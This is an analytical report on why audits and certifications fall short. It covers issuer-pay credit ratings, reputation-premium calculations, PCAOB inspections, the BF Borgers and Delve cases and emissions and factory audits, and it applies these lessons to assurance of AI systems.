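Credit rating agencies changed whom they charged in the 1970s, which made it possible to test whether payment by the rated company affects ratings. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, while its rival Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors until 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's before S&P began charging issuers. Afterwards they rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average, and the gap disappeared.

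Because Moody's rated the same bonds, a general improvement in bond quality can't explain the change. The rise also occurred only for bonds that probably brought in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating, where a conflict of interest should have the most effect.

Higher ratings aren't necessarily less accurate, however. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) finds that, over the same period, agencies predicted default more accurately and promptly after they began charging issuers, relative to agencies that charged investors. The proposed explanation is that a contract with the issuer gives the agency more private information. Both effects may be real, since the same contract can give the agency better information and put more pressure on it to please the issuer.

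### Can reputation keep auditors honest?

The lemons model leaves out reputation. A provider that earns more than its costs has something to lose, and that may be enough to keep it honest. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, found that customers can rely on this only if the price exceeds costs by enough that a seller who cheats loses more in future profits than it gains. Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, similarly concluded that high-quality goods must sell for more than they cost. The premium also repays sellers for what they invested in their reputation.

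We can derive the condition for an auditor as follows. Let *D* be what the auditor saves in a year by selling shallow work as deep, and let *m* be the premium, the auditor's yearly profit above the cost of deep work. Let *b* be the discount factor, the value today of £1 received next year. Let *p* be the chance each year that shallow work is discovered and the auditor loses the premium for good.

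A provider that cheats for one year gains *D* immediately. With probability *p*, it gives up *m* in every later year, and that stream is worth

*bm* + *b*²*m* + *b*³*m* + … = *bm*/(1 − *b*).

Honesty pays if the expected loss is at least as large as the gain:

*pbm*/(1 − *b*) ≥ *D*, which means *m* ≥ *D*(1 − *b*)/(*pb*).

A provider that planned to cheat every year would face the same condition. With *D* = 100 and *b* = 0.9, in thousands of pounds, the premium has to be as follows:

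| Chance of exposure each year | Average time until exposure | Premium needed (£000 a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 years | 22 |
| 10% | 10 years | 111 |
| 2% | 50 years | 556 |

If exposure is likely, a modest premium is enough to keep the provider honest. If the chance of exposure is only 2% a year, the premium must be more than five times what the provider would save by cheating, and its clients must pay that on top of the £100,000 that the extra work costs. Suppose the clients together will pay at most £350,000 a year more than shallow work costs. The premium can then be at most £250,000, so reputation keeps the provider honest only if the chance of exposure is at least 4.4% a year.

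The figures also assume that clients leave forever. Bolton and colleagues cite the downfall of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen as an example of severe punishment, but other firms may be punished less severely. If clients came back after three years, the premium needed at a 50% chance of exposure would rise from £22,000 to £82,000. A new firm that might soon run out of money or sell itself to a competitor will also care less about distant profits. With *b* at 0.8, it would need a premium of £50,000 even if clients never came back.

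Shapiro (1982), in *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation*, showed that reputation works imperfectly because it rewards quality only after a delay. How well it works also depends on the amount of competition. Baghai and Becker (2016), in *Reputation and competition in the credit ratings market*, point out that strong competition drives down the premium for a good reputation, while a lack of competitors leaves customers of a disgraced seller with no other seller to turn to.

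Baghai and Becker also studied how S&P tried to recover lost business. In July 2011 the agency discovered inconsistencies in how it rated one type of commercial mortgage bond and withdrew its preliminary ratings from a deal that was nearly complete. The deal failed, and S&P got no work rating that type of bond for more than a year. It then rated these bonds 0.1 to 0.3 notches (steps on the rating scale) higher than its rivals Moody's and Fitch rated the same bonds, and gradually regained market share. The gap was larger for big deals and for issuers that brought many deals to market. In other types of commercial mortgage bond, S&P's standards did not change relative to its rivals'.

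This counts against the view that reputation protects quality. S&P needed issuers to hire it again, and higher ratings were a way to attract them. An AI auditor can likewise be known to relying parties as thorough and to clients as easy to work with. If clients choose the auditor and relying parties take little notice, an auditor exposed as lenient may lose very little business.

### How likely is exposure for an AI auditor?

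The chance that a shallow auditor is exposed depends on a chain of events. Suppose the auditor has 20 clients a year and misses a serious fault in 8% of its audits. If a quarter of those faults cause a public incident, and outsiders trace half of the incidents back to the audit, each audit has a 1% chance of exposing the auditor. Across 20 independent audits, the chance of exposure is about 18%, and the premium needed is about £61,000.

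If the audit report is confidential, or doesn't say what the auditor tested, outsiders might trace only one incident in 20 back to the audit. The yearly chance of exposure then falls to 2%, and the premium needed rises above £550,000.

A shallow audit can hurt an auditor's reputation only if someone discovers what it missed, which is harder when failures are rare. A safeguard against cyberattacks could be defective for years before anyone exploits it. Bias in a hiring tool may do harm every day and still be hard to detect, because each rejected applicant sees only their own result and not how the tool treats everyone else.

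Frequent updates make blame harder to assign. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, as developers adjust the model or the software around it. If something goes wrong six months after the audit, the auditor can say, perhaps truthfully, that the company has changed the system since. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors state the conditions under which their findings hold, which would make that claim easier to check.

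Public incident reports help buyers judge the quality of audits, especially if they name the auditor and the version it examined. Independent testing can also help. Anyone can probe a public chatbot, so outside researchers may find a fault that its auditor missed. They would have much more trouble testing hiring software that only employers can buy.

A higher chance of exposure is less useful if careful auditors are exposed too. On the same figures as the 18% case, a deep auditor with 20 clients has about a 5% chance each year of being blamed for a fault it missed despite careful work. If relying parties can't distinguish bad luck from negligence, honesty is worth less to an auditor, and the premium needed to sustain it roughly doubles, from £61,000 to £120,000. Reports that describe what the auditor examined would therefore help honest providers as well as expose dishonest ones.

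### When few people understand the certificate

Even if every certificate were true, quality could stay low because too few people knew what the certificates meant. *AI as a Credence Good* (Zhang, Li and Bao, 2026) models this with two companies that sell competing AI services. Each chooses between a basic version and a more reliable one that is slower and costs more to develop and run. A company with the reliable version decides how much to spend on certification, and then both set their prices.

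Certification in the model is always truthful, but only a share λ of users understand it. The others choose mainly by price and speed, even though they would benefit from the reliability too. If reliability is worth *v* to each user and each user loses ℓ from the delay, the average user sees an advantage of λ*v* − ℓ in certification.

For example, suppose reliability is worth £20 to each user, the delay costs each user £2, and the reliable version costs £4 more per user to run. The net benefit is then £14 per user. If 30% of users understand the certificate, the average user sees an advantage of 0.3 × £20 − £2, or £4. That just covers the higher running cost and leaves nothing to pay for development, so neither company develops the reliable version. If 60% understood it, the average user would see an advantage of £10, and a company could recover a modest development cost.

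Zhang and colleagues prove that, under some conditions and for a range of development costs, the only equilibrium is for both companies to offer the basic service, although society would be better off if one offered the reliable version. They call this a quality trap. It is not a coordination trap, because neither company would gain from offering the reliable version even if it expected the other to offer it. Under other conditions, the model has two equilibria, one in which both companies offer the basic version and one in which both offer the reliable version.

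The result depends on strong assumptions. In the model, users who don't understand certificates draw no conclusion when a product lacks one, whereas a cautious customer might become suspicious. The model also has only one round of competition, so companies can't build a reputation. Zhang and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that reputations form slowly when users can't tell whether an AI system's answer was right.

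The model also describes companies that sell AI services rather than audits, and it assumes that certificates are truthful, which is optimistic for the audit market. If some certificates come from careless auditors, users have to judge the auditor as well as understand the certificate, so fewer of them will be able to reward a deep audit.

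## What does financial auditing show about how audit quality falls and recovers?

Economists have studied financial auditing more than any other kind of assurance. Companies pay their own auditors, and investors rely on the reports without seeing the work behind them. In 2002 the United States put auditors under public inspection, so researchers can test whether inspection raises quality where reputation has failed to protect it.

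### Finding a fault and reporting it

Many researchers start from a definition that DeAngelo (1981) gave in *Auditor size and audit quality*. As Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng quote it in *Measuring Audit Quality*, audit quality is the joint probability that an auditor will both "discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report the breach". In symbols,

quality = P(discover) × P(report, once discovered).

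An auditor's chance of finding a fault depends mainly on skill, time and access, while its chance of reporting that fault depends mainly on its independence. In the hiring-tool example, a deep audit found 80% of serious faults and a shallow one found 20%. A shallow auditor that reports everything it finds has a quality of 0.2. A deep auditor has a quality of 0.8 if it never gives in to the client, and still has 0.4 if it gives in half the time. Stricter independence rules can therefore do little to improve audits that find few faults.

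Auditors face pressure that can lower the second probability. Nathan Lundstrom, an accounting researcher who worked as an auditor for five years, says in the University of Kansas' *Inspection reports expose audit firms to litigation, study finds* (2020) that "you have to keep your client happy" while looking for what the client did wrong.

Nobody can observe either probability directly, and *The State of Audit Quality* (Doxey, Mathews and colleagues, 2025) reports little agreement even on what audit quality means. Researchers therefore use indirect measures. These include going-concern opinions, in which an auditor warns that a company may not survive the coming year; restatements, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published; and the findings of inspectors who review the auditor's files.

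### Enron, Andersen and public inspection

Enron, an American energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding debts and overstating its profits. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was one of the world's five largest accounting firms and also earned large consulting fees from Enron. Andersen's staff had shredded Enron documents, and in June 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. Andersen gave up auditing public companies that summer. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm.

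American accounting firms reviewed one another's work until Congress replaced that arrangement in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect every firm that audits companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. The PCAOB inspects firms with more than 100 of these clients every year and the rest at least every three years, and it must publish a report on each inspection. The new regime was meant to make people believe the accounts that companies already published. It did not itself require companies to disclose more, as Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2019) point out in *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*.

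### What the inspectors find

Inspectors check whether an auditor gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. If the evidence falls significantly short, they list the audit in Part I.A of the firm's inspection report. A firm's deficiency rate is the share of its inspected audits listed there. The rates below come from Thomson Reuters' *Audit Deficiency Rate Drops in 2024 in Sign of Improvement* (2025) and, for the Big Four in the first two years, from its *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year* (2025). The Big Four are Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, whose clients make up about 80% of the value of the US stock market.

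| Inspection year | All firms | Big Four |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 29% | 12% |
| 2021 | 34% | 16% |
| 2022 | 40% | 26% |
| 2023 | 46% | 26% |
| 2024 | 39% | 20% |

The 39% rate is the share of inspected audits that fell short, not the share of all audits. Inspectors choose most files because they look risky and only some at random, as Thomson Reuters explains in *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results*. Suppose a firm does 1,000 audits, of which 100 are risky. If 30% of the risky audits and 5% of the others are deficient, the true rate is 7.5%. Inspectors who pick 50 risky audits and 10 others will find about 15 or 16 deficient ones, a rate of 26%. If they pick 30 of each the next year, the rate drops to about 18%, even though the auditors work as before.

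A deficient audit can also reach the right conclusion. Aobdia, in *The Validity of Publicly Available Measures of Audit Quality*, treats inspection findings as a measure of the auditor's process, which can be poor even when the client's accounts are correct. NACD, an association of company directors, notes that very few restatements or changed opinions result when auditors correct the deficiencies. This is fairly reassuring about the accounts, although the firm that did the deficient audit usually makes the corrections too. It is less reassuring about the audits, because an auditor who skips the evidence and happens to be right adds nothing to what the company already said about itself.

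### Does inspection make audits better?

Every auditor of an SEC-registered company in the United States came under inspection, so there is no obvious domestic comparison group. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compares auditors abroad instead. Foreign companies with shares in the United States need auditors whom the PCAOB may inspect, but some governments refused to let its inspectors in. The study found no difference between auditors in the two groups of countries before inspections began. Afterwards, auditors open to inspection issued more going-concern opinions and reported more material weaknesses, which are serious flaws in a company's financial controls. Their clients also managed their reported earnings less. The effect appeared both in countries with their own audit regulator and in countries without one.

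*PCAOB International Inspection and Audit Quality*, a doctoral thesis by Song (2012), reports similar evidence. Clients of auditors that the PCAOB could not inspect received fewer going-concern opinions and had higher abnormal accruals, which are unusual accounting adjustments that can make profits look higher.

However, going-concern opinions are a doubtful measure of audit quality. Aobdia found that audits with such an opinion were more likely to be deficient, perhaps because an auditor who has already warned investors feels safer doing less work. An increase in warnings might therefore partly reflect auditors' caution rather than more thorough audits. Lamoreaux's other two measures don't have this problem, and they moved in the same direction.

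Gipper and colleagues studied this question using share prices. If investors trust a company's accounts more, a surprise in its earnings should move the share price further. They measured this response over the three days around each earnings announcement and compared American companies with foreign companies listed in the United States, whose auditors the first inspections did not cover. The response among American companies rose by almost 20% relative to the foreign companies, so a surprise that used to move the price by 1% would now move it by nearly 1.2%.

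The rise was no larger among Andersen's former clients, where a reaction to the Enron scandal should have been strongest, and it was larger among companies exempt from the Act's costly audits of internal controls. This makes it less likely that Enron or other reforms explain the rise. Small auditors allow a cleaner comparison because the PCAOB took three years to inspect them all, and the response also grew as inspections reached them. This is good evidence that investors believed audits had improved, but it can't establish how far they were right. In an earlier version of the paper, *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (2015), Gipper and colleagues say they have not shown that the benefits of inspection exceed its costs.

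Clients bear some of the costs. *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (DeFond and Lennox, 2015) found that when inspectors reported more deficiencies in a firm's audits of internal controls, the firm later issued more adverse opinions to clients who deserved them and charged higher fees. Auditors may then also do better work for clients whose audits aren't inspected. *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality* (Fung, Raman and Zhu, 2017) studied companies from 55 countries that had no US listing but shared an auditor with companies that did. It found that audits of the companies without a US listing improved after the auditor's first inspection.

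The evidence that oversight boards improve audits is weaker outside the United States. Carson, Lamoreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Establishment of National Public Audit Oversight Boards*, studied similar boards around the world over 20 years and found some evidence of improvement. But the results varied with the measure of quality and the research design. According to Amsterdam Business School's summary, *Auditing the auditors*, publishing the findings and enforcing the rules seem to account for part of the effect. Hanlon and Shroff (2022), in *Insights into auditor public oversight boards*, surveyed 170 inspectors in 20 countries, who also thought auditors responded mainly to avoid public criticism and enforcement. Some added that auditors cared more about keeping fees low than about raising quality.

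### BF Borgers

BF Borgers, a Colorado firm, became one of the busiest auditors in the country while failing its inspections. According to the law-firm blog Securities Lawyer 101, the PCAOB found deficiencies in all 11 audits it reviewed in 2021 and all 11 it reviewed in 2022. The deficiency rate in an earlier round was 89%. Over roughly the same years, the firm grew from about 72 clients to more than 170. Beyoud, White and Iacone (2024) report in *Trump Media's accounting firm has a 100% deficiency rate* that the firm did not hire more staff to handle the extra work, and that one person was responsible for 147 audits. By 2023, BF Borgers ranked eighth in the United States by number of publicly traded clients.

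In May 2024 the SEC charged the audit firm BF Borgers and its owner, Benjamin Borgers, with fraud. The SEC's announcement (2024) describes how staff copied the working papers from a client's previous audit, changed the dates and passed them off as new. The papers recorded planning meetings that never took place and reviews that nobody carried out. Winston & Strawn's *SEC Charges Audit Firm BF Borgers With Fraud* (2024) reports that one employee signed off papers under several people's usernames within seconds. The charges covered work for 369 clients in more than 1,500 filings between January 2021 and June 2023, and at least 75% of the filings relied on audits or reviews that broke the PCAOB's standards.

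The firm paid $12 million and its owner paid $2 million, without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC also permanently barred both from auditing public companies. The penalties come to about $38,000 per client. The sanctions also affected other companies, more than 170 of which had to look for new auditors at once, according to the NZ Herald.

Inspectors noticed the problem early, so the failure came afterwards. In at least two full inspection rounds, they found every audit they reviewed deficient before anyone closed the firm. In the reputation model, exposure drives clients away, but this firm's client list kept growing. Slow publication may explain some of this, since PCAOB findings often come out after long delays, according to Bloomberg Law's *BF Borgers Collapse Reveals Uncomfortable Truth About Accounting*. The firm also told clients that its work met the standards.

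The kind of client probably mattered more. About 84% of the clients traded over the counter, outside the large stock exchanges. A small company with few investors to impress still needs a signed audit by law, and it may look for the cheapest one. *The Association between PCAOB Inspection Reports and Seasoned Equity Offering Discounting* finds that clients of small auditors whose inspections found deficiencies had to sell new shares at a larger discount, but companies with no plans to sell shares avoid that cost. Their market looks like the single low outcome described earlier, in which nobody rewards depth, and the legal requirement only adds to the demand for shallow audits.

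### Clients who leave a disgraced auditor

DeAngelo argued that large auditors have more to lose from poor work and so have more reason to be accurate. Andersen's fate fits the claim that they have more to lose, since its clients began to leave in early 2002, well before its conviction. But clients of a firm under criminal charges also had to worry that it might soon be unable to sign their accounts or compensate investors who sued. We therefore can't infer from their departure how much they cared about Andersen's reputation for careful work.

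Japan offers a better test because investors there rarely sued auditors. ChuoAoyama, PwC's Japanese affiliate and one of the country's largest audit firms, had approved the accounts of Kanebo, a cosmetics company whose managers were committing a huge fraud. In May 2006 the Japanese regulator suspended ChuoAoyama for two months. *Audit Quality and Auditor Reputation* (Skinner and Srinivasan, 2012) found that around a quarter of its clients left. Larger companies and those with more room to grow were most likely to leave, as one would expect if they needed investors' trust more. *Stock market reactions to audit failure in Japan* (Numata and Takeda, 2010) found that news of the poor audits also lowered the share prices of ChuoAoyama's clients.

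So reputation has some force even without lawsuits. But the clients left after a regulator had suspended the firm, and about three-quarters stayed. The suspension exposed the bad work and also gave clients a practical reason to find another auditor. The earlier calculation of the premium that keeps an auditor honest assumed that every client leaves for good after exposure. If only a quarter leave, and the auditor loses only a quarter of its premium, the premium has to be four times as large. At a 10% yearly chance of exposure, it rises from £111,000 to £444,000, well above the £250,000 that clients in that example were willing to pay.

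The effect of reputation may also wear off. ChuoAoyama reopened as Misuzu and soon collapsed. Murase, Numata and Takeda found in *Reputation of Low-Quality Big 4 and Non-Big 4 Auditors* that clients more concerned about their reputation tended to switch away from Misuzu, but that sensitivity to reputation fell after the collapse.

### The PCAOB since 2025

In 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, but the Senate removed that provision, so the board still has a legal duty to inspect auditors and publish reports. However, the SEC has replaced all but one of the board's members, slashed its budget and required substantial staff cuts, according to *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), a CLS Blue Sky Blog post by George Kramer, who worked as a lawyer at the PCAOB for 12 years.

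The PCAOB's new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, took office in February 2026. In June he set out plans to revamp inspections and a new standard on quality control inside audit firms (Cohn, *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*, 2026). In August the board planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*, 2026). In November it approved a strategy for 2026 to 2030 and a budget of $350 million for 2027, which still needs the SEC's consent. Enforcement will concentrate on misconduct that causes demonstrable financial damage (Umesh, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*, 2026). If the board applies that strictly, a firm like BF Borgers could copy its working papers for years without being penalized, because no one could yet point to a loss.

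The first results under the new board came out in August 2026. In the 2025 inspections, the Big Four's combined deficiency rate fell from 20% to 8%. Deloitte and EY each had a rate of 5%, PwC 9% and KPMG 13%, while the next two firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, still had rates of 34% and 33%. The Center for Audit Quality, which represents the audit profession, takes the lower rates as a sign that firms are fixing the problems inspectors had found (*PCAOB Inspection Reports*, 2026).

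Kramer doubts that audits improved so much in a year. He estimates that the earlier trend would have led to a rate of 14% to 17%. EY's rate had been 37% in 2023 and 28% in 2024. The four reports' dates span nine weeks, whereas the previous year's reports all had the same date, and he suspects that some firms persuaded the board to remove findings that its staff had proposed. He calculates that there is only a 1 in 14,000 chance that the overall fall was due to sampling luck. However, a change in how inspectors chose the files could also have lowered the rate, without anyone doing better work or hiding anything. Kramer admits that his explanation is speculative, and outsiders can't check it because the law keeps the draft reports confidential.

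The weakening of the PCAOB could help show whether American auditing was in a coordination trap before 2002 or whether the market produces shallow audits whenever nobody is checking. In the first case, two decades of inspection may have moved auditing to a better equilibrium, and quality should mostly hold up as inspection weakens. In the second, quality should fall. The deficiency rate is a poor guide, because a more lenient inspector would also report fewer deficiencies. Restatements and the response of share prices to earnings would be better evidence, but they may take years to accumulate, and lawsuits will continue to discipline auditors in the meantime.

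### What AI assurance shares with financial auditing

AI auditors usually have the same awkward relationship with their clients as accountants do, and relying parties see just as little of their work. Even in accounting, decades of reform have not removed the client's influence. Sarbanes-Oxley moved the power to hire and fire the auditor from managers to the audit committee, a group of independent directors. Yet 21 experienced Big Four partners told researchers that the chief executive or finance chief often still had the most influence over the choice of auditor, according to the American Accounting Association's summary of the study.

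Financial auditing has several protections that AI assurance mostly lacks. Detailed standards set out what evidence an auditor needs, so an inspector can identify missing evidence in a file. New York's rules for hiring-tool audits leave so much open that an inspector would often have nothing to compare the file with. Financial auditors also need a licence. The SEC ended BF Borgers's public-company work in a day by barring it, whereas an AI auditor in most markets could lose every client and start again under another name.

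Investors can also sue. A shareholder can calculate a loss from the fall in the share price, and Lundstrom found that published inspection findings expose audit firms to more litigation. By contrast, a rejected job applicant may not know that the software was at fault, let alone who audited it. Japan's experience suggests that assurance can work to some extent without lawsuits. But shareholders there marked down the shares of ChuoAoyama's clients when the auditor failed, and few buyers of AI audits face such a quick and visible penalty.

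A PCAOB for AI would need to start with standards, because inspectors, courts and licensing bodies all need a rule to judge the work against. But BF Borgers shows that standards alone may not be enough. It had detailed standards to follow, and companies kept hiring it after inspectors reported that it had broken them.

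## How do certification mills arise, and why do they survive?

A certification mill is a provider that issues favourable reports or certificates with little or no real checking. One example is the audit firm BF Borgers, which kept winning clients while inspectors found every audit they reviewed deficient. In 2026 a former customer accused Delve, an American software company, of supplying data security reports from such mills to hundreds of businesses, many of which sold AI products.

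### What a SOC 2 report is

A SOC 2 report is an accountant's report on how well a company protects the data it handles. Suppose the vendor of the hiring software wants to sell to a bank. The vendor would handle applicants' names, addresses and work histories, so the bank's purchasing department asks for a SOC 2 report. The vendor hires a firm of certified public accountants (CPAs) to examine its security measures, called controls, under standards from the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA). A Type I report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type II report also covers whether they worked over several months.

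No law requires a SOC 2 report, but many large customers won't sign a contract without one. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*, only specified parties who know enough about the system may receive the report, and accountants never use the word "compliance" in these examinations. The accountant gives an opinion on the controls and doesn't certify the company, yet software companies routinely advertise themselves as "SOC 2 compliant".

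The company describes its own system and lists its controls. The auditor has to design the tests, carry them out and write the conclusions. Dozens of software vendors now sell tools that help with the evidence, some of which connect to a client's systems so that nobody has to send the auditor screenshots. Most of these vendors are not accounting firms and can't sign a report, so some refer their clients to CPA firms, which are often small and sometimes have overseas operations. A small firm that gets most of its work from one vendor has good reason to please both the vendor and the client.

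In February 2026, a month before the accusations against Delve became public, several CPAs warned in the same article that vendors' promises of speed were pushing accountants to cut corners. Terry O'Brien, a director at the audit firm Schellman, said that some firms' reports were identical apart from the client's logo.

### The accusations against Delve

Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar dropped out of MIT in 2023 to build Delve, which promised to use AI to get companies through security audits in days. Its valuation soon reached $300 million, according to The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper. In December 2025 an anonymous emailer told hundreds of Delve's clients that a spreadsheet linking to their draft audit reports had been open to the public. The following March, a client using the pseudonym DeepDelver published an analysis of the leaked files, *Delve – Fake Compliance as a Service*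 (2026).

The most quoted figure, as Corporate Compliance Insights summarised it, is that 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports were nearly identical. DeepDelver's own count shows only that 493 of the 494 files share one stock sentence about scanning devices, and the files could otherwise differ. Delve attributed the similarities to standard industry templates, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*, and a shared sentence in a system description is weak evidence of fraud.

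The auditors' conclusions are harder to explain that way. DeepDelver says that some drafts already contained test results and a final verdict before the client had supplied a signature or a description of its business. All 259 Type II reports among the 494 files state that the auditor could not test the control for announcing changes in key staff because the client had made no significant changes. Even if each company had a 95% chance of making none, the chance that all 259 made none would be about 1 in 590,000. All 259 also list cyber insurance as a control but give a conclusion about security incidents instead, which is the kind of mistake that copying produces.

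These files were drafts, however, so a careful auditor could have discarded the prepared conclusions and done the tests before signing. DeepDelver alleges that auditors signed the same text, and that over 99% of Delve's clients in a six-month period went through two firms, Accorp and Gradient. Only the auditors' working papers could show what those firms checked.

DeepDelver, writing as a client, also says that Delve supplied minutes of board meetings that never took place, and that a public web page listed its client's security measures before the client had done any work. The client adopted policies it knew were inaccurate because it had no time to rewrite them. This first-hand experience adds detail, but it also means that the main witness took part in the conduct and has reasons to put most of the blame on Delve.

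#### The denial and what followed

Kaushik told clients that the December email contained false claims and that their audit reports were valid. The Tech reports that the founders later called the accusations a coordinated smear campaign. On April 3, Delve said it had found evidence that a malicious actor had posed as a customer, according to a timeline from Infinity Compliance. That could explain the leak, but not why the files contained the same conclusions. A day later, Kaushik apologised for operational gaps during rapid growth and offered all customers free new audits from a new network of auditors.

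Investors and customers began to distance themselves from Delve before any ruling. Hills reports in Villpress that Y Combinator's chief executive told the press the start-up accelerator had asked Delve to leave because trust had broken down. TechDaily's *Controversy Surrounds Compliance Startup Delve* reports that Insight Partners, which had led a $32 million investment in the company in 2025, also distanced itself. Clients including Wispr Flow and 11x announced they were moving to competitors.

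Another client, the AI software project LiteLLM, suffered a malware attack that March while its website still displayed the security credentials it had obtained through Delve, according to *Delve did the security compliance on LiteLLM* (2026). The attack embarrassed Delve, but it doesn't show that the audits were fake, because a thorough auditor might also have missed the weakness.

The AICPA has been more cautious. In a notice on its website, *System and Organization Controls*, it says it is looking into anonymous allegations about an unnamed compliance vendor. It promises to act against any members it finds to have broken professional standards, and it can refer unlicensed firms to state regulators. The notice makes no finding. The Journal of Accountancy reports that by November 2026 the AICPA had also proposed changes to the criteria accountants use in SOC 2 work and was piloting a certification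 for AI systems with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. The main American accounting body is therefore entering AI assurance while it deals with doubts about its security reports.

### Privacy seals that attracted the wrong sites

The Delve affair is one disputed case. Researchers have measured how lenient certification works in several older markets where the data are better.

TRUSTe sold seals that websites could display to show that they respected visitors' privacy. Benjamin Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, checked the certified sites against safety ratings from SiteAdvisor, whose software tested websites by downloading their files and giving them email addresses to see how much spam arrived. SiteAdvisor judged 5.4% of the TRUSTe-certified sites untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of all the sites it tested. The difference remained when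 Edelman compared only complex commercial sites.

Edelman's explanation resembles Akerlof's account of used cars. A well-known shop gains little from a seal because people already trust it, while a dubious site gains a lot. If the certifier turns few applicants away, the dubious ones make up a growing share of its customers. A visitor who understood this would trust a site less after seeing the seal. The ratings show that the seal was a poor guide to what most visitors cared about, but they don't show that the sites broke TRUSTe's own rules, because they covered spam and harmful downloads more than privacy policies.

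The Better Business Bureau's competing privacy seal was harder to get, and Edelman did not find the same pattern among the sites that held it. But far fewer sites applied for it.

In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission charged TRUSTe with skipping more than 1,000 of the annual reviews it had promised between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe settled for $200,000, or less than $200 per skipped review. A serious annual review of a website would probably have cost more than that.

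### Vehicle tests and competition

Drivers in New York State must have their cars' emissions tested and can choose among thousands of private garages. Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and Toffel (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, studied 28 million of these tests at more than 11,000 garages. Garages with more competitors nearby passed a considerably higher share of the cars they tested. They were also more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed, which gave them a reason to be lenient. New garages used leniency to win business from established ones.

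State rules limit what garages can charge, so an easy pass is one of the few other ways they can compete. SOC 2 providers can compete on both price and ease of passing. Delve first offered DeepDelver's company a price of $15,000, which the company bargained down to $13,000. After the company mentioned a competitor, the price fell to $6,000, with a second security certificate and a 200-hour penetration test (a simulated attack by security experts) included. At $150 an hour, the test alone would cost $30,000. DeepDelver says it never took place.

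Thomas Hubbard (2002), in *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?*, found a similar pressure in California, where drivers were 30% more likely to return to a garage for their next test if it had passed their car than if it had failed it.

An inspector's character affects pass rates less than one might expect. In *Ethical Spillovers in Firms*, Pierce and Snyder (2008) followed inspectors who worked at more than one garage and found that their pass rates moved towards the norm at each garage. The same inspector, with the same training and equipment, was stricter at one garage than at another. Training more inspectors would therefore do little to improve this market.

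### Factory audits

Training does make a difference in factory audits. Western clothing and electronics brands use auditors to check whether their suppliers' factories obey rules on safety, pay and working hours. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 such audits in dozens of countries. Audit teams reported fewer violations when they had less training or experience, were all male, or included someone who had audited the factory before. They also reported fewer when the factory paid for the audit.

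In DeAngelo's terms, poor training makes an auditor less likely to discover a violation, and being paid by the factory may make the auditor less likely to report it. Having visited the factory before could do both, because the auditor might look less carefully the second time or might not want to contradict the first report.

The study controls for many other differences, but it can't prove that payment by the factory causes leniency, because factories that pay for their own audits might be better run. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, which assigned auditors and changed their pay at random, provides stronger evidence.

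#### The Ali Enterprises fire

On September 11, 2012, a fire killed more than 250 people at Ali Enterprises, a garment factory in Karachi. Many workers died behind locked exits and barred windows. Weeks earlier, the factory had received a certificate under SA8000, an international standard for working conditions that covers health and safety. Walsh and Greenhouse (2012) reported in *Certified Safe, a Factory in Karachi Still Quickly Burned* that the Italian certifier RINA had issued the certificate and left the inspection to a local contractor.

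RINA denied responsibility, and in 2020 a Pakistani court convicted two men of starting the fire deliberately. But arson doesn't explain why so many people couldn't get out. An inspector should have been able to notice that escape routes were missing without special expertise.

The body that oversaw SA8000 certifiers had also accredited RINA. The brands relied on RINA's certificate, RINA relied on a contractor's visit, and the oversight body mostly saw RINA's procedures rather than the factory itself. With so many organisations involved, each can assume that another has done the checking.

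### What keeps mills in business

#### Buyers who need only the certificate

A driver who takes a car for an emissions test wants the sticker rather than the reading. Similarly, a software company that needs a SOC 2 report to close a sale wants only the report, unless it also wants to find its own security faults. A careful audit can harm such a company, because it takes more staff time and may produce a report that puts customers off. Under New York's Local Law 144, an employer that only wants permission to use its hiring software is in much the same position as the driver.

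Buyers like these aren't victims of a mill, at least at first. DeepDelver's company suspected that its evidence would fail a real audit, but accepted Delve's assurance that no client had ever failed. The company complained seriously only when some of its customers asked for documents it didn't have.

#### Customers who don't read reports

DeepDelver found that quite a few large customers ticked a box without looking at the report. Others asked for the penetration test and the latest risk assessment, and the company lost several deals as a result. Whether a mill's report is worth buying depends largely on the mix of these two kinds of customer.

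Suppose a company has 20 possible customers, each worth $20,000 in profit, and a careful audit costs it $40,000 more than a mill's report. Customers who read a mill's report reject it. If a share *r* of customers read reports, using a mill loses the company 20 × $20,000 × *r*, or $400,000*r*. The careful audit pays if

400,000*r* > 40,000, which means *r* > 0.1.

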